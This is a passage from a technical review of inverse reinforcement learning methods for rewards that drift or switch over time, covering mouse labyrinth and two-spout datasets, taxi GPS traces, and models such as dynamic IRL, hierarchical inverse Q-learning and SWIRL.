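All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. The shortest route there from the entrance takes six steps between nodes, with three options at each junction, and the mice learned it after about ten drinks. Late in the night, they took this route on about three quarters of their trips from the entrance to the port.

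The dataset suits the study of changing goals because each visit to the maze starts and ends at home, and nobody trained the mice or gave them a task. Ke and colleagues also used it for their switching model. The dataset's main drawback is that nobody knows the animals' true rewards, so researchers can check a fitted reward only against behaviour and common sense.

### Water, then home

For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues fitted two reward maps (the choice of two is discussed under model selection, below), one with a large reward at the water port and the other with a large reward at home. The weight on the water map was high at the start of a run and then fell, while the weight on the home map rose. Home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds, and the other nodes had little reward throughout.

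Ashwood and colleagues used the model's time-varying rewards to simulate 200 mouse trips of eight steps each. Of these, 191 reached the water port, compared with 199 of the 200 real trips. None of the simulated mice reached it with rewards from two fixed-reward methods. This is probably because a fixed reward has to make home attractive enough to explain the return journey, so a simulated mouse that starts there has little reason to leave.

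Ashwood and colleagues attribute the fall in the water weight to satiation and fatigue, but the timing allows other explanations. Nearly all the mice reached the port within eight one-second steps, so the crossover falls at about the time they arrived. They then got one drop, and the port stayed dry for the next 90 seconds. The weight may have fallen because a mouse was less thirsty or because it had learned there was nothing more to drink. Either change could be sudden, and Zhu and colleagues argue that abrupt steps describe such behaviour better than smooth drift.

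The mice without a water port also had a home map whose weight rose during the run. Their second map gave some reward to many nodes across the maze, a very low reward to home and a very high reward to a node near home. Ashwood and colleagues call it an "explore" map because a positive weight on it, as at the start of the run, makes a mouse want to leave home and enter the maze.

That map describes where the mice went better than how they explored. Rosenberg and colleagues found that an exploring mouse needed about 83 visits to dead ends to see half of them, whereas a random walker needed about 139. The mice did this largely by avoiding reversals and alternating left and right turns, so their next move depended on where they had just been. In dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, the policy depends only on the current node and the time, so it can model a mouse leaving home but not a mouse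 choosing a corridor because it hasn't been there recently.

The two cohorts' rewards are also hard to compare because their best-fitting discount factors differ. Ashwood and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the lowest fitted best for the thirsty mice and the highest for the others. The discount factor is probably making up for something missing from the model, since these values, taken literally, would mean that thirsty mice plan about three steps ahead and the others about a hundred in the same maze. A different discount factor implies different rewards for the same choices, so a reward of 2 in one cohort may not mean the same as a reward of 2 in the other.

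### A typical run, not a change of mind

The weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ is indexed by time but not by mouse or run, so every trajectory in a fit shares one time course. If the water weight falls at second six, it falls then for all of them. This only makes sense if the runs are alike, and most runs in the labyrinth differ from each other.

Ashwood and colleagues therefore selected similar runs before fitting. They wrote each run as a string of nodes and measured how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one string into another. A clustering algorithm grouped the runs by this distance, and they kept the largest cluster. They set the clustering threshold to yield about 200 runs per cohort. They then cut long runs and padded short ones with time at home so that all had the same length. The selection also left out each animal's first 25 or so runs, when it was still learning the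 maze.

The ten thirsty mice made over a thousand runs between them, so the fit used fewer than a fifth of them. The chosen runs also contained unusually little exploration. Rosenberg and colleagues found that thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and that after a drink they went on exploring about 90% of the time. A fit with only "water" and "home" maps describes the direct trips to the port and back. The fit may lack an explore map for this cohort because the clustering had already removed most of the exploration.

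Sharing a time course across runs can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose every mouse switches abruptly from water to home, with one fifth of them switching at each second from four to eight. The share still heading for water then falls in steps from 100% to zero, so a single weight curve fitted to all the mice slopes downwards over several seconds, even though no mouse switched gradually. The smooth curves from the labyrinth are therefore weak evidence that any mouse's reward drifted, but better evidence that, among similar runs, water mattered more early on and home mattered more later.

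A shared time course is easier to defend for stereotyped movements such as reaching, because one reach resembles another far more than one visit to a labyrinth resembles the next. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that time-varying cost weights predicted people's reaching movements better than fixed weights did, across subjects and postures.

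The method also needs over a hundred trajectories, according to Ashwood and colleagues, because a single decision may give no evidence about which goal is active. For example, a mouse that steps out of a dead end might be going home or to the water. The method learns a separate reward for every state in every map. This is practical for 127 nodes, where a fit to about 4,000 decisions took 20 minutes on a laptop, but would become impractical in a much larger state space.

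### Motifs with weights that change over time

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* avoids the need for matched runs by estimating a separate set of weights for each recording. It also replaces goal maps with motifs, which are features of state-action pairs that the method learns from how one state follows another. The transition probabilities factor as

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu(s')\, q(s'),$$

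where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of motif values, $\mu(s')$ is a matching list for the next state, and $q(s')$ is a probability distribution over states. The same motifs then express the soft Q-function as $Q_t(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top u_t$. Fitting the behaviour means finding the weights $u_t$ that make the recorded actions likely, without solving a planning problem after every adjustment. To recover the reward, the method subtracts the part of $Q_t$ that comes from future value:

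$$r_t(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w_t, \qquad w_t = u_t - \gamma \sum_{s'} V_t(s')\,\mu(s')\,q(s').$$

As with goal maps, behaviour does not determine the individual motifs. It determines at most the space that they span.

On a simulated three-by-three grid with nine tasks, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. In the labyrinth, the motif study recovered one reward each for water seeking, home seeking and exploration, using runs that Ke and colleagues' method had already divided into these three modes. Both tests used task or mode labels assigned in advance, so the motif study's method did not have to discover when the reward changed.

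The experiments with smoothly changing weights used other data, including films of a mouse moving freely, with a random-walk prior on $u_t$. A small neural network inferred human labels such as "turning left" or "rearing" more accurately from the weights than from the output of three competing methods. But the method estimates the weights for a test recording from that same recording, so the result shows that they describe behaviour well but does not test whether they predict it. This experiment also did not recover any rewards, because calculating $w_t$ requires $V_t$, which involves a sum over all possible actions that is intractable when actions are continuous. The method can in principle recover a drifting reward in a discrete maze, but none of these experiments tested this.

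The motif study also applied dynamic inverse reinforcement learning to selected labyrinth runs. The resulting maps matched the reference rewards of Ke and colleagues more closely than the motif-based rewards did, and the method did not need the division into three modes. However, it required repeated runs of identical length, and according to the study, selecting such runs may distort the behaviour's natural statistics.

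### Trackers that keep forgetting

All these methods fit a finished recording. An online tracker instead updates its estimate with each new observation, and the size of the update determines whether it can follow a change. A simple rule, $x \leftarrow x + \mu(y - x)$, moves the estimate $x$ part of the way towards a new observation $y$. If the step size $\mu$ shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations so far, then $x$ is their average, and the thousandth observation hardly moves it. If $\mu$ stays at 0.1, the last seven observations carry about half the weight. A larger constant step reduces the weight of old observations faster but also makes the estimate follow more of the noise.

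*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) applies a constant step size to inverse reinforcement learning. Each demonstrator is a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts its strategy's parameters $\theta$, following a noisy gradient to increase its expected reward $R(\theta)$. The observer sees the successive values of $\theta$ and works out the gradients from the differences between these values.

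The observer keeps its own point in the same parameter space and moves it along these gradients, giving the most weight to those measured near it. It also adds random noise at every step, so the point never settles. If the reward is fixed, the long-run density of the point's visits is proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $\beta$ is a constant set by the two step sizes. The logarithm of a histogram of the visits therefore recovers the shape of $R$.

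For changing rewards, Krishnamurthy and Yin assume that $R$ jumps between a finite number of functions according to a Markov chain that neither side knows. What the tracker does depends on how its step size $\mu$ compares with the jump rate $\eta$:

| Speed of the reward | What the tracker follows |
|---|---|
| Much slower than the tracker ($\eta \ll \mu$) | In effect, a single constant reward |
| About the same ($\eta \approx \mu$) | A random path whose direction changes whenever the reward jumps |
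| Much faster than the tracker ($\eta \gg \mu$) | An average of the rewards, weighted by how often each occurs |

The last case is the same blending problem. Even in the middle case, the result describes how the estimate moves but does not bound its distance from the current reward. All three results hold in the limit as the step size shrinks to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) repeats the analysis and leaves the finite-sample case for a later chapter, so the theory does not give the number of observations needed after a jump.

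The assumptions are also hard to meet with an animal. An observer can see a mouse's steps but not the gradients by which it improves its strategy. The proof also requires the jumps in reward to be independent of the demonstrators' parameters. This condition fails if a mouse's reward changes because it went to the port and drank.

### Updating during a run without a changing goal

A reward estimate can change during a demonstration even if the reward itself does not. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who cannot wait for a trajectory to finish. Their example is a gunman moving through a building, where rescuers need to infer the destination in time to evacuate people.

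After each new action, their algorithm improves its policy once and adjusts its reward parameters once. One unfinished trajectory contains little information, so a penalty keeps the parameters close to values learned beforehand from related tasks. The algorithm also completes the trajectory by simulating what the demonstrator would do next under the current policy, then compares the result with a full simulated run from the same starting point. Without the simulated completion, it would treat each new action as the last one and ignore where the demonstrator was heading.

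Liu and Zhu assume that the demonstrator has one fixed reward, so their estimate moves because the observer learns more. Their strongest guarantee is for rewards that are linear in their parameters. It bounds the regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss of the best single reward chosen in hindsight, by an amount that grows logarithmically with the number of steps. If the goal changes halfway, the best single reward may be a poor compromise between the two goals, and an algorithm can do nearly as well as that compromise without identifying either one.

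A late change is even harder to detect because the loss for the action at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which gives earlier actions more weight. A tracker with a constant step size gives more weight to recent actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor mouse's ten steps towards the water have almost three times the total weight of its ten steps home, so the estimate would still lean towards water at the end of the round trip.

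## Fitting rewards that switch between a few goals

A switching model assumes that the demonstrator has a few fixed rewards and follows one of them at a time. A hidden variable, the mode, indicates which one is active. When the mouse turns from water to home, the mode changes and both rewards stay as they were. If the mouse gets thirsty again, the first mode returns, so the thirsty stretches of all the runs can be used to estimate the same water reward. On a 25-cell grid, a model with two modes needs 50 reward numbers and a handful of switching probabilities, however long the runs are, while the drifting model with two maps needed 150 numbers for 50 steps.

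Each run can also switch goals at its own times, so the runs don't have to share a time course. But the observer then has to work out when the switches happened.

### When the switch times are known

If somebody supplies the switch times, the observer can cut the trajectory at each one and solve an ordinary fixed-reward problem for every piece. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, do this with a method that goes back to Ng and Russell in 2000. It treats the demonstrator's choices as optimal rather than noisy. For a fixed policy with transition matrix $P_\pi$, the value of each state is linear in the reward:

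$$v = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r.$$

The requirement that the observed action be at least as good as every other action then becomes a set of linear inequalities in $r$. Among the rewards that satisfy them, the method looks for one that makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives. It also penalises the sum of the absolute rewards so that most states get zero. The problem is convex, so a solver finds the best solution from any starting point.

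The inequalities conflict when applied to a whole trajectory with several goals. The corridor mouse steps right from cell 5 on the way out and left on the way back, and often the only reward that makes both moves optimal is zero everywhere. Cutting the trajectory into pieces removes the conflict, and the method then imposes the inequalities only on the states visited within each piece.

The test was a version of the computer game Snake on a 48-by-48 grid. The snake heads for the one cell that holds a reward, and after it eats, a new reward appears at random. The snake took 2,022 actions, and the reward moved 48 times. In every segment, the cell with the largest estimated reward was the one that held the actual reward. The optimal action under the estimated rewards matched the snake's action 94% of the time. Each segment took about 9 milliseconds to process.

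The snake is an easy case, though, because each segment ends when the snake reaches the reward. Anyone who knows the switch times could find each reward from the snake's position at the end of the segment. An observer of mice could similarly cut each run when the mouse drinks, but that would assume that drinking changes the goal, and whether it does is often what the study is meant to find out.

### Adding a hidden mode

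In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) inferred the switch times along with the rewards. "Locally consistent" means that each reward explains the behaviour in some segments of a trajectory, but no single reward explains the whole trajectory. Their example is a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

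Their model has $K$ rewards, each a weighted sum of known features of the state. Write $z_t$ for the mode at time $t$. On arriving in state $s_t$, the demonstrator may change mode, with a probability that depends on the state and on the previous mode:

$$\Lambda_{ij}(s_t) = P(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i,\, s_t).$$

The demonstrator then follows the Boltzmann policy of the current mode. It computes each policy as if its reward were permanent, so this model also assumes that the demonstrator doesn't anticipate switches. Nguyen and colleagues defend the assumption for cases where the demonstrator learns the cause of a switch, such as slow traffic, only on reaching it.

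The switching probabilities can come from a separate table for each state or from a logistic function of a few observed features, such as traffic speed. The tables are simpler but give no information about states that nobody visited. The logistic function extends to those states and needs far fewer parameters. For two modes on a network of 193 road segments, the tables have 386 free probabilities, while a logistic function with speed and a constant has four weights.

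### Inferring the mode from a few moves

Suppose for now that the observer knows the rewards and the switching probabilities, and only the mode is hidden. The mouse is in a long corridor with water at the left end and home at the right. At each step the mode persists with probability 0.95. The mouse steps left with probability 0.8 in the water mode and 0.2 in the home mode.

Let $b$ be the observer's current belief that the mouse is in the water mode. Before the next move, the belief has to allow for a possible switch:

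$$p = 0.95\,b + 0.05\,(1-b).$$

Bayes' rule then takes account of the move. After a step left, the new belief is

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)},$$

and after a step right, 0.8 and 0.2 change places. This procedure is called filtering, and it uses only the moves seen so far.

After a long run of lefts, the belief that the mouse is seeking water settles at 0.98. It cannot reach 1, because the mouse might have switched goals just before the latest move. One step right lowers it to 0.78, which still favours water, since a thirsty mouse steps right one time in five. A second step right lowers it to 0.43, so the filter takes two moves to favour the new goal, even though the mouse behaves quite differently under the two goals.

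If the goals are more alike, so that the mouse steps left with probability 0.55 in the water mode and 0.45 in the home mode, no run of lefts lifts the belief in the water mode above 0.82. Each left is weak evidence for water, and at 0.82 the allowance for a switch lowers the belief by as much as a left raises it. It would then take six rights in a row to bring the belief below one half, and a mouse with these probabilities rarely makes that many.

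More trajectories would make the estimates of the 0.55 and the 0.45 more precise, but they would not solve this problem, because the belief about a given moment depends on the few moves around it. An observer can know both rewards precisely and still not know which one was active at a given moment.

Some moves carry no information about the mode. For example, a mouse in a dead end has to turn back whatever it wants. After such a move, only the first step of the update changes the belief, pulling it towards one half. Ten such moves in a row would lower the belief from 0.98 to 0.67.

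### Dating a switch in hindsight

An observer with a finished recording can also use the moves that came later. Suppose a long run of lefts is followed by a long run of rights, with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The belief in the water mode is then:

| Move | Live filtering | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last left | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Last left | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| First right | 0.78 | 0.20 |
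| Second right | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Third right | 0.16 | 0.01 |

In hindsight, the belief that the mouse still wanted water falls below one half between the last left and the first right, which is the most likely moment for the switch. The live filter, which uses only the moves so far, falls below one half a move later. Most of the gain from hindsight comes quickly. After three more rights, the belief that the mouse still wanted water at the first right has fallen from 0.78 to 0.23.

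Later steps also show when a move was a slip. If the mouse steps right once and then returns to a long run of lefts, the live belief dips to 0.78, but the revised belief for that step is 0.98.

Hindsight helps less with the similar goals. For the same sequence of moves, the belief is 0.55 at the last left and 0.45 at the first right, so it crosses 0.5 at the correct point, but the time of the switch is very uncertain.

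The forward-backward algorithm computes these revised beliefs. A forward pass calculates $f_t(i)$, the joint probability of the actions up to time $t$ and of being in mode $i$ at that time. A backward pass calculates $b_t(i)$, the probability of all later actions given mode $i$ at time $t$:

$$f_t(i) = \pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_j f_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{ji}(s_t),$$

$$b_t(i) = \sum_j \Lambda_{ij}(s_{t+1})\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(j).$$

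The backward pass starts from $b = 1$ at the last step. The probability of mode $i$ at time $t$, given the whole trajectory, is proportional to $f_t(i)\,b_t(i)$. With two modes and 20 steps, there are about a million possible mode histories. The recursions sum over all of them with about 80 multiplications in each direction, because the future depends on the past only through the current mode and state.

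Nguyen and colleagues also report the single most likely history. The Viterbi algorithm finds it with a similar recursion that keeps the best path into each mode instead of summing over paths. This history divides the behaviour into clear segments, but it doesn't show how uncertain that division is, and it leaves out short visits to a goal. In the example, suppose the mouse makes $n$ rights in the middle of a long run of lefts. Treating them as a visit to the home mode multiplies the probability of the history by $4^n$, and the two extra switches divide it by $19^2 = 361$, so the algorithm reports a change of goal only if the visit lasts at least five moves. If the move probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the visit would have to last at least 30.

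### Learning the rewards at the same time

In practice the observer knows neither the rewards nor the switching probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues estimate them with expectation-maximization, the procedure that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used to sort whole trajectories:

1. Start from random rewards and switching probabilities, and compute the policy for each mode.
2. Run the forward-backward algorithm on every trajectory. This gives the probability of each mode at each step, and of each pair of modes at neighbouring steps.
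3. Re-estimate the switching probabilities. In the table version, $\Lambda_{ij}(s)$ is the expected number of changes from $i$ to $j$ on arriving in $s$, divided by the expected number of arrivals in $s$ from mode $i$.
4. Adjust the reward of each mode $i$ to increase $\sum_t P(z_t = i)\,\log \pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)$, summed over all trajectories. A step that is 90% likely to belong to the water mode counts mostly towards the water reward.
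5. Recompute the policies and repeat from step 2.

If the switching probabilities are zero, the procedure reduces to sorting whole trajectories. Each round never lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum, so Nguyen and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

They first tested it on two simulated five-by-five grids where every move succeeded with probability 0.85. In one, the demonstrator headed for a destination and preferred to travel either over land or over water. It could change its preference in only two cells, with probability 0.5 in one direction and 0.7 in the other. With up to 1,500 trajectories, the fitted model's log-likelihood came close to the true model's, while the method that sorts whole trajectories scored well below.

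In the other grid, a demonstrator that met a barrier gave up and returned to its starting point with probability 0.27. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through one particular barrier cell. The logistic rule still estimated the switching probabilities in that cell accurately, because it had learned the effect of barriers elsewhere.

The real data were GPS traces of 59 Singapore taxis that made the same trip. The model let a taxi's speed affect switching between two rewards, one for driving straight to the destination and one for detouring along particular roads. Drivers in the direct mode almost never left it, while those in the detour mode tended to stay in it at low speed and leave it at high speed. Sorting whole trajectories produced two versions of the direct reward and missed the detour.

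This is weaker evidence than the grids provide. Nobody asked the drivers what they intended, and speed depends on the road. In the trajectory that Nguyen and colleagues show, the driver is slow on an uphill slip road, and the inferred switch comes when the driver turns into a faster road. A driver with one fixed route in mind would behave the same way. The score was the average log-likelihood of all 59 trajectories, including those used for fitting. Sorting whole trajectories is a special case of the switching model, so the switching model should score at least as well on the fitted data even if no driver ever changed plans.

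### What the reviewers doubted

NIPS accepted the paper and published the anonymous reviews with the replies. One reviewer was not convinced that the small grids justified a new model. Another thought the model was too complex for its purpose and pointed out that the user has to know the number of rewards beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues had tried three rewards on the taxi data and gone back to two because two of the three came out alike. They left a more principled way to choose the number to future work.

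A third reviewer noted that the grids described each cell with only two or three features, so a single reward was bound to do badly. The reviewer suggested that one reward might have been enough with richer features. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that this is sometimes true but said they were studying problems where it is not.

A good fit from any model in this section cannot show whether the goal changed or the description of the state left something out. Suppose the state in the corridor example records both where the mouse is and whether it has drunk yet. A single fixed reward then explains the whole round trip, because it can be high at the water before the drink and high at home afterwards. A switching model with two modes would fit the same trip.

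The reviewer also asked why speed should affect switching and not the reward itself. Nguyen and colleagues replied that drivers learn a road's speed only when they are on it, so they cannot plan around it. The reviewer said this cleared up a misconception. Still, a taxi driver probably has a fair idea of which roads are slow.

### Leaving the number of goals open

Surana and Srivastava proposed a switching model in 2014 that does not fix the number of modes. *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments* (Surana and Tannenbaum, 2015), a report to the US Air Force, describes this model. The Air Force wanted software that could interpret movements in surveillance video.

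The model allows an unlimited number of modes but makes it unlikely in advance that many of them are in use. Its prior, a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, has two levels. The upper level gives every possible mode an overall popularity $w_j$. The popularities add up to one, and typically a few modes have nearly all of the total. The lower level draws the switching probabilities of each mode at random around the average

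$$\mathbb{E}[\Lambda_{ij}] = \frac{c\,w_j + \kappa\,[i=j]}{c+\kappa},$$

where $[i=j]$ is 1 if the two modes are the same and 0 otherwise. The constant $c$ ties the switching probabilities to the shared popularities, so that all modes tend to lead to the same popular few. The constant $\kappa$ is the "sticky" part, which makes modes persist. With $c=1$ and $\kappa=9$, a mode with popularity 0.3 lasts from one step to the next with an average probability of 0.93.

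Without stickiness, a model with unlimited modes can fit one stretch of behaviour by switching rapidly between several nearly identical goals. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a common fault of earlier models that did not fix the number of modes in advance.

Surana and Tannenbaum fit the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It repeatedly draws a mode for every step, a reward for every mode in use and a set of switching probabilities, each conditional on the current values of the others. Over many rounds, the draws approximate the range of values that the data support. A new mode appears when the existing ones explain some stretch of behaviour badly enough, and unused modes drop out.

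In a simulated town, agents switched among three destinations. After 5,000 rounds of sampling, the switching model's rewards formed three clusters, one for each destination. The sampled rewards of a single-reward model never settled, since no one reward made the agents' moves likely. The switching model also correctly predicted the later part of an agent's path from its start, while the single-reward model's forecast jumped from one destination to another.

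The simulation made the problem much easier because the reward could combine only four features, one that penalised buildings and one for each destination, so the three goals were already represented in the features. The prior's settings, $c$, $\kappa$ and the rate at which popularity falls off, all influence how many modes appear. The user no longer has to choose the number of modes but still has to specify how readily the model should add one.

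Computing time is another drawback, because every new draw of a reward requires solving a planning problem. Zhu and colleagues warn that this can become intractable even in moderately sized environments. They also prefer to set the number of goals by hand, so that researchers can decide how finely to divide behaviour. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also infers the number of goals, but gives each whole trajectory a single reward.

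### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

Zhu and colleagues' own model, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, has a simpler switching rule than the model of Nguyen and colleagues. The probability of switching depends only on the current mode, not on the state, as in the model Surana and Tannenbaum describe. With a fixed number of modes, $\Lambda$ is therefore a single $K \times K$ table. The fitting procedure is again expectation-maximization with the forward-backward algorithm, but the reward step calculates the reward directly instead of searching for a good one.

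For each mode, the method first draws a subset of the recorded steps, including each step with a probability equal to its current chance of belonging to that mode. It then counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. Call these frequencies $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$. Under the Boltzmann policy, differences in value equal differences in log-probability:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log\hat\pi(a\mid s) - \log\hat\pi(b\mid s).$$

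Each $Q$ is an immediate reward plus a discounted future value. Moving the future values to the other side gives

$$r(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + c(s), \qquad \mu(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The data do not determine $c(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Zhu and colleagues write the equations for each state as a linear system and take the smallest least-squares solution, which makes the rewards in each state average zero over the actions. If a mouse chooses between two actions with equal future value and takes the first 80% of the time, their rewards are 0.69 and −0.69. The method then updates $Q$ with the new rewards and repeats until the values converge. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second version estimates the future values from the recorded steps.

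Choosing $c(s)$ in this way is a normalisation, like economists' practice of fixing one action's reward, and it restricts the form the reward can take. Suppose a mouse enjoys being at the spout whatever it does there. The fitted rewards cannot express this directly because they average zero in every cell, so they reward each step towards the spout instead. The normalisation does not change predicted behaviour in the same maze, but it can make predictions for an altered maze wrong.

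Because this reward has a separate value for every state-action pair, the fitted policy can reproduce the observed action frequencies exactly. A hidden Markov model with one table of action frequencies per mode, and no rewards or planning, would therefore predict just as well. High prediction scores support the division into modes, but not the claim that the mouse is maximising the inferred reward.

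This may also help explain why the method beat a single-reward version of dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. The maps in that version depend only on the state, so they cannot fit every policy. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in an iterative search.

### Results on the grid and in the labyrinth

Zhu and colleagues used 1,024 trajectories on the simulated grid with barriers. The agent always began by heading for the far corner. It had a chance of switching at barriers, and a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step if it had not finished. The fitted model's average probability for the "abandon" mode followed the true course over time, including the jump at step eight. The drifting model overestimated this probability early on and underestimated it after the jump.

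The results for the policies themselves were more mixed. The switching model's squared error in state values, measured under the true reward, was 5.6 for the "goal" policy and 6.4 for the "abandon" policy. With a well-chosen smoothness setting, the drifting model had a lower error for the "goal" policy, at 3.0, but it had trouble recovering the "abandon" policy.

For the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues used the selected runs that Ashwood and colleagues had prepared, 200 from thirsty mice and 207 from mice that were not short of water. They held out a fifth of each set. With two modes, the model gave the thirsty mice one policy that led straight to the water port and another that led back to the entrance and stayed there. The water mode was likely at the start of a run and became less likely as the run went on. A switch from the water mode to the entrance mode was more probable than a switch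 back.

The second group of mice had a homing mode like the first group's and an "exploring" mode. Zhu and colleagues report that a mouse in the exploring mode was more likely to leave it at the next step than to stay. This would mean that exploration lasted less than two moves on average, which is very short for an intention. The mode may be a catch-all for irregular moves that fit neither a goal nor a plan.

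The switching model predicted held-out runs better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in both groups, which Zhu and colleagues read as evidence that rewards change in steps rather than drift. However, the switching model had some advantage because they fitted it from ten random starting points and kept the fit with the highest log-likelihood on the test set, so the test runs were not fully held out.

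A single table of switching probabilities also doesn't account for where the animal is or how long it has pursued its current goal. In this model, a thirsty mouse is as likely to turn for home in a random corridor as at the water port, and as likely to stop seeking water after a minute as after a second. Ke and colleagues and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) relax these assumptions by letting switches depend on more than the current mode.

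### Two spouts and three strategies

The last dataset came from nine thirsty mice that chose repeatedly between a left and a right spout. Only one spout gave water at a time. Once a mouse had made at least 20 choices and 75% of its last 15 were correct, the water moved to the other spout. The data covered 64 sessions of about 87 choices each.

There is no maze here, so Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the mouse's last three choices and whether each was correct, which gives 64 states. Longer histories predicted new sessions less well because the number of states grew faster than the data could fill them. Versions with several modes predicted the mice's choices much better than a single mode did. Zhu and colleagues chose three modes, partly because three were easy to interpret:

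| Mode | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after water, change sides after none | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stay after water, choose at random after none | 64% |
| Exploration | Change sides whatever happened | 56% |

Exploration appeared mostly right after the water moved and lasted only a few choices. It was more likely when the mouse had been in the exploitation mode before the move. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that exploration is a deliberate response by an engaged animal, unlike the random choices of the disengaged mode.

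The modes seem to capture something real about the mice, since success rates differ so much between modes. But a thirsty mouse presumably wants water in all three. The method has to explain every regularity in behaviour by a reward, so it assigns one to "changing sides" in the exploration mode. A mouse whose goal never changed could make the same choices if it was unsure where the water had gone.

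## Making switches depend on history

Thirst, fatigue and frustration build up, so a model of them needs some record of past events. The switching model of Zhu and colleagues has no such record, because the chance of a switch depends only on the current mode.

In the simulation, the agent changed policy at a barrier with probability 0.3, however many barriers it had already hit. If the probability instead started at 0.15 and rose by 0.15 at each later barrier, 85% of agents would still be trying after one barrier, compared with 70% under the constant probability. After four barriers, 13% would still be trying, compared with 24%. No constant probability can produce both the 85% after one barrier and the 13% after four.

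Real animals can look memoryless for quite a while, though. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, let hungry and thirsty mice choose repeatedly between a food spout and a water spout. The mice chose in long bouts, and the lengths of the bouts fitted a memoryless chain with a 6% chance of switching at each choice. What a mouse had collected earlier did not significantly affect the length of its next bout. But the chance of repeating a choice fell as the opposite need grew, so a chain with fixed probabilities would be wrong over a whole session. (They measured thirst as the water a mouse would still drink before it was sated, which an observer can only know afterwards.)

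Extra modes can make up for memory that a model leaves out. Suppose the water mode consists of two modes with the same reward, and the mouse must pass through both before it can turn for home. If it leaves each with probability 0.1 per step, its chance of turning for home, if it hasn't already turned, is zero at the first step, 5% at the tenth and 8% at the fortieth. The pair behaves like one goal that weakens with time, but an observer might count it as two goals. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) describes how extra states "mop up" structure that a model neglects, such as switches that depend on how long the current state has lasted.

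### SWIRL

Ke and colleagues call their model SWIRL, for switching inverse reinforcement learning. It makes the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is:

$$\Lambda_{ij}(s_t) = P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i,\, s_t).$$

If the chance of switching depends on location, it also depends indirectly on the past. A mouse next to the water port has probably just drunk, and a mouse far away has probably not drunk for some time. Nguyen and colleagues use nearly the same rule, but with the state the demonstrator has just reached instead of the one it is leaving. Location is a rough substitute for memory, because two mice in the same corridor and the same mode have the same chance of switching, even if one drank ten seconds ago and the other an hour ago.

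SWIRL also lets each mode's reward and policy depend on the last $L$ states through state augmentation, which treats every sequence of $L$ states as a single state. With $L=2$, a mouse in cell 9 of the corridor is in state (8, 9) if it came from cell 8 and in state (10, 9) if it came from cell 10. Ordinary planning then works on the larger set of states. Zhu and colleagues used the same method in the two-spout task, defining the state as a mouse's last three choices and their outcomes.

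Fitting again uses expectation-maximization. Each round plans every mode's policy as if its reward were permanent, runs the forward-backward algorithm, and then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\sum_i P(z_1 = i\mid \xi)\,\log p_i \;+\; \sum_{t,i} P(z_t = i\mid\xi)\,\log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_{t-L+1},\dots,s_t)\\
&+\; \sum_{t,i,j} P(z_t=i,\,z_{t+1}=j\mid\xi)\,\log \Lambda_{ij}(s_t),
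\end{aligned}
$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory and $p_i$ is the probability of starting in mode $i$. A fit typically takes 50 to 100 rounds.

The first sum depends only on the starting probabilities, the second only on the rewards (through the policies) and the third only on the switching probabilities, so each can be maximised separately.

Removing one or both kinds of history gives simpler models, which Ke and colleagues used for comparison:

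| Variant | Chance of a switch depends on | Reward depends on | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-1 | Mode | Current state | Zhu and colleagues |
| I-2 | Mode | Current and previous state | None |
| S-1 | Mode and current state | Current state | Nguyen and colleagues |
| S-2 | Mode and current state | Current and previous state | None (full model) |

These are versions of the earlier models fitted with SWIRL's own solver. The version of Zhu and colleagues' model is also only a loose match, because their rewards are defined over state-action pairs.

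### The simulated grid

Ke and colleagues first tested SWIRL on a five-by-five grid with a home reward and a water reward. In the water mode, the agent earned a reward for entering the water cell and another for leaving it, but nothing for staying there. It tended to switch to the home mode after visiting the water, and back to the water mode after visiting home. The researchers generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps and fitted the model to 80% of them.

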